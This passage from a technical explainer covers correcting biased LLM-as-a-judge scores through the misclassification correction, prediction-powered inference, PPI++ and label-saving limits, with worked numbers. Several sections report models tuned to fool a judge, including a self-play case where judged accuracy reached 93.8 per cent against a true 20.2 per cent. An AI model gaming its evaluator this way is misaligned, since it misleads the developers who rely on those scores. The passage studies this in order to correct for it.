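In the tax example, the advisers graded some of the answer pairs that the judge had already compared. A developer can use such a sample to correct the judge's scores as well as to test the judge. The developer measures how the judge's verdicts differ from people's on a few hundred answers and adjusts the score on thousands of others, without needing to know whether length, tone or something else misled the judge. But every model needs its own human labels, and using a judge usually reduces the number needed by less than one would hope.

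### Why more verdicts don't remove bias

Suppose that 54.5 per cent of a model's answers are right, but a judge accepts 60 per cent. The 95 per cent margin for random error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is 9.6 points with 100 verdicts and 1.0 point with 10,000. The bias is 5.5 points at both sample sizes. With 10,000 verdicts, the developer would report 60 per cent, plus or minus 1, a range that excludes the true score of 54.5 per cent.

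A judge that usually agrees with people can still have a large bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with people on 85 per cent of answers can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. In another of their examples, the judge marks answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and every model answers correctly wherever the judge does, and on some other questions too. Each extra correct answer differs from the judge's and is marked wrong, so the judge ranks the models in reverse order.

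More comparisons can't separate quality from style either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* analyses a common correction, a Bradley-Terry model that gives each answer a quality and adds a bonus if the answer is elaborate. If you raise the quality of every elaborate answer by one unit and lower the bonus by one unit, the model predicts the same verdicts. In 48 sets of real verdicts, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold gave no information about the size of the bonus. Fitting the model still produces a "debiased" score, but only by assuming that elaborate answers are no better on average.

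The paper offers two remedies. One is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so that only the style differs. The other is to get trusted labels for at least ten or so answers and keep the correction only if it brings the scores closer to those labels.

### The misclassification correction

Suppose that a fraction θ of a model's answers are right. The judge accepts a share t of the right answers (the true-positive rate) and a share f of the wrong ones (the false-positive rate). The judged rate p, the share of all answers it accepts, is

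p = θt + (1 − θ)f

This is the pass-rate formula from the self-play experiments in different letters. Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = θ(t − f), so

true rate = (judged rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The same formula works for win rates if "right" means that people prefer the answer and "accepts" means that the judge prefers it. Rogan and Gladen used the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judges.

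If a judge has a true-positive rate of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, a judged rate of 0.60 corresponds to a true rate of (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.85 − 0.30) = 0.545. If the false-positive rate is 0.45, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.45)/(0.85 − 0.45) = 0.375. Two models can therefore have the same judged score even though one is right 17 percentage points less often.

Lee and colleagues show that the raw score is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. The bias changes direction at a true rate of f / (f + 1 − t), or 0.67 for the first set of error rates, where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. The judge also shrinks the gaps between models, as described earlier, to t − f times their true size.

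### Why each model needs its own error rates

Reusing error rates measured on an old model's answers can badly distort the corrected score, as Zhou's self-play experiment shows. Before training, the judge had a true-positive rate of 0.964 and a false-positive rate of 0.651. After training, it passed 93.8 per cent of answers. With the old error rates, the corrected accuracy would be (0.938 − 0.651)/(0.964 − 0.651), or 92 per cent, but the true accuracy was 20.2 per cent. Training had made the judge accept more wrong answers, and correcting with the old rates would count them as right.

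A judge's error rates can differ a lot between models even if nobody has tuned a model to the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

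The correction made things worse because it divides by t − f. For Qwen's answers, t − f was 0.38, but for Gemma's it was 0.09, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any mistake in the error rates. When Fiedler used separate rates for each model, the estimated difference was about zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

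Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for each model, and the difference in t − f between models, with confidence intervals. These values can warn of a problem, but good values don't guarantee a good estimate. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in t − f was small enough to be chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

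### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average directly, without estimating the two error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists with many machine-learning predictions and few real measurements. For a judged score, it is

estimate = judge's average on many answers + average of (human − judge) on a few

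The second term estimates the judge's bias, whatever its cause. If N answers have only a judge's verdict and n others also have a human label, the 95 per cent confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (human − judge) / n + variance of judge / N)

Judge verdicts are cheap, so N can be very large, and the width then depends almost entirely on the first term.

Take the model with a true rate of 0.545. The judge marks 10,000 of its answers and accepts 60 per cent. People and the judge both mark another 400, chosen at random, with these results:

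| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 185 | 33 |
| People reject | 55 | 127 |

The human score minus the judge's score averages (33 − 55)/400 = −0.055, so the corrected estimate is 0.600 − 0.055 = 0.545. The two scores differ on 88 answers, so the variance of the difference is 88/400 − 0.055² = 0.217. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.217/400 + 0.24/10,000) = 0.047, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 49.8 to 59.2 per cent.

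That is barely better than ignoring the judge, since the 400 human labels alone give a margin of 4.9 points. A refinement, PPI++, improves on this by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the many − judge's average on the few)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is 0.54, which cuts the margin to 4.1 points.

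The next table compares the methods using the standard large-sample formulas. The last column is for a model that its developer has tuned to the judge, with a false-positive rate of about 0.45 and everything else unchanged.

| Method | Ordinary model | Model tuned to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60.0% ± 1.0 | 60.0% ± 1.0 |
| 400 human labels alone | 54.5% ± 4.9 | 37.5% ± 4.7 |
| Misclassification correction | 54.5% ± 7.5 | 37.5% ± 11.1 |
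| Prediction-powered inference | 54.5% ± 4.7 | 37.5% ± 5.3 |
| PPI++ | 54.5% ± 4.1 | 37.5% ± 4.4 |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest intervals, but both are wrong. The misclassification correction gives the widest. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for large samples, this correction always has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference. For the tuned model, even prediction-powered inference does worse than the human labels alone, because the judge disagrees with people so often that its verdicts add more noise than information.

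Lee and colleagues worked out when the misclassification correction beats using the human labels on their own. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct more than 85 per cent of the time to meet their condition, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met it, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval.

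The misclassification correction's one real advantage is that the labelled answers don't need the same mix of right and wrong as the answers being scored. Suppose the developer of the ordinary model labels a set in which 80 per cent of answers are right. The judge would wrongly reject 12 per cent of the set and wrongly accept 6 per cent, so prediction-powered inference would add 6 points and estimate 66 per cent. The misclassification correction would still give 54.5 per cent. But it works only if the judge's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers are the same in both sets, which is doubtful if the labelled answers come from another model. A developer who has labelled a random sample of the model's own answers might as well use PPI++.

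Even PPI++ can give an inaccurate estimate when the judge is poor. On Fiedler's biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its confidence interval narrowly excluded the true value. Estimates with a second judge were too high by a similar amount, so the error may have come from labelled questions that happened to favour Gemma.

All these methods also treat the human labels as correct. If the raters miss the same errors as the judge, as the crowd workers did in the Berkeley imitation study, the correction will not account for those errors. Corrected scores are subject to the winner's curse if a developer uses them to choose between versions.

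### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. They assume that each answer is either right or wrong, that the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, and that people label a random sample. They consider only methods that are unbiased and don't use the content of the prompts. Under these conditions nothing beats PPI++ with the best λ, and n human labels with a judge are worth at most

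n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without one, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 labels are worth at most 133, no matter how many verdicts the judge gives.

The main result of "Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier" is a limit on how much a judge can help when it is no better than the model it grades. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, the squared correlation between its scores and the human labels (ρ²) can't exceed 0.5. Combining the judge's scores with the human labels then gives at most the precision of twice as many human labels.

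Suppose, for example, that a model is right 90 per cent of the time and that the judge agrees with people on 90 per cent of the model's answers. At best, the judge rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. ρ² is then 0.44, and 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores give as precise an estimate as 180 labels alone. At worst, the judge accepts every answer. It still agrees with people 90 per cent of the time, but it saves no labels.

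The twofold limit may not apply when the judge grades a much weaker model, because the judge then makes far fewer mistakes than the model. Suppose a judge misgrades 10 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Adding its scores to 100 human labels can make them worth 164 labels if the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and 249 if it is right 30 per cent of the time. More generally, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of the labels by at most eight, instead of two.

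Tuning a model to the judge can remove most of the precision gained by adding the judge's scores to the human labels. If the weak model's developer trains it until the judge accepts 65 per cent of its wrong answers instead of 10 per cent, 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores give an estimate only as precise as 107 human labels would alone.

In experiments on MMLU, the potential saving in labels stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, the saving with GPT-4 as judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving slightly, and it then rose just above a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B.

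The limit also doesn't apply if grading is much easier than answering. A reference answer written by an expert might make grading that easy. Writing one takes human time, but it can be reused to grade every later model.

### Choosing which answers people label

The proof assumes that the answers people label are chosen at random. It may be better to have them label the answers that the judge is most likely to get wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out how to do this within a fixed budget.

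Their simpler rule still labels at random but chooses the best share to label:

share = √((cost of a verdict / cost of a label) × D / (V − D))

For yes-or-no labels, D is the share of answers on which the judge and people disagree, and V is the variance of the human labels. Suppose a judge's verdict costs 1 per cent as much as a human label. For the ordinary model in the example, D is 0.22 and V is 0.248, so people should label 28 per cent of the answers. If the judge disagreed with people on only 5 per cent of answers, people would need to label about 5 per cent. For the tuned model, D is larger than V, so the rule is to drop the judge and have people label every answer.

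The second rule sends each answer to a human with a probability proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that answer. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer divides each difference, human score minus judge score, by that probability. If an answer had a one-in-four chance of being labelled, its difference counts four times.

Sending humans more of the answers the judge is likely to misgrade helps only if the judge does much worse on some answers than on others and the developer can predict which. This is hard to predict before there are any labels, and the judge's own confidence may be a poor guide. It could be especially poor for a model tuned to the judge, because the judge may be most confident when it accepts that model's wrong answers. Sampling by confidence would then rarely send those answers to a human, and the few that were sent would get very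 large weights. The estimate would still be right on average, but it could vary greatly from sample to sample.

Before starting, a developer also needs to know roughly how many labels to collect. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for this and points out that even a judge whose scores correlate only modestly with people's reduces the number. It assumes one human rater per answer and doesn't deal with inconsistent raters.

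In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) choose answers for a different purpose, to estimate how well a judge's scores track people's. Their method draws 20 random subsets and measures how closely the judge agrees with several other models on each. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to that on the full set. Compared with a single random subset, this reduced the average error by 18.7 per cent and the number of labels needed by 32.5 per cent. However, the estimate is no longer unbiased, and the method works only if the other models are reasonable stand-ins for people. If they make the same mistakes as the judge, the chosen subset may be no better than a random one.

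### Using rough knowledge of the judge's errors

With only a few dozen labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be far off. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce this estimation error by accepting a small bias. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates the true rate, true-positive rate and false-positive rate by finding the values that together make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable. It considers only error rates within a plausible range calculated from the human-labelled answers. For the ordinary model in the example, the false-positive rate would have to lie between about 27 and 34 per cent.

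In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with methods such as PPI++, roughly as much as adding 10 per cent more human labels would. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30 per cent. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

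The method depends on the ranges set for the judge's error rates. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case of fixed error rates and found that wrong values leave a bias that no amount of data removes. A developer who took the ranges from an earlier version of a model, before tuning it to the judge, would have the same bias. Very wide ranges rule out little, so the method gains almost nothing from them.

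### Doing without human labels

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) replaces the human labels with labels from several imperfect raters, which can be language models. The method assumes that the raters' mistakes are independent of one another, given the correct label and features of the text such as its difficulty. According to the paper, methods like prediction-powered inference are preferable when human labels are available and this assumption is doubtful.

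The assumption that judges make independent mistakes is very doubtful for models tuned to a judge, since the answers that fooled one judge in Zhou's experiments also tended to fool the others. A method that relies on this assumption could count the judges' agreement as evidence that those answers were right.
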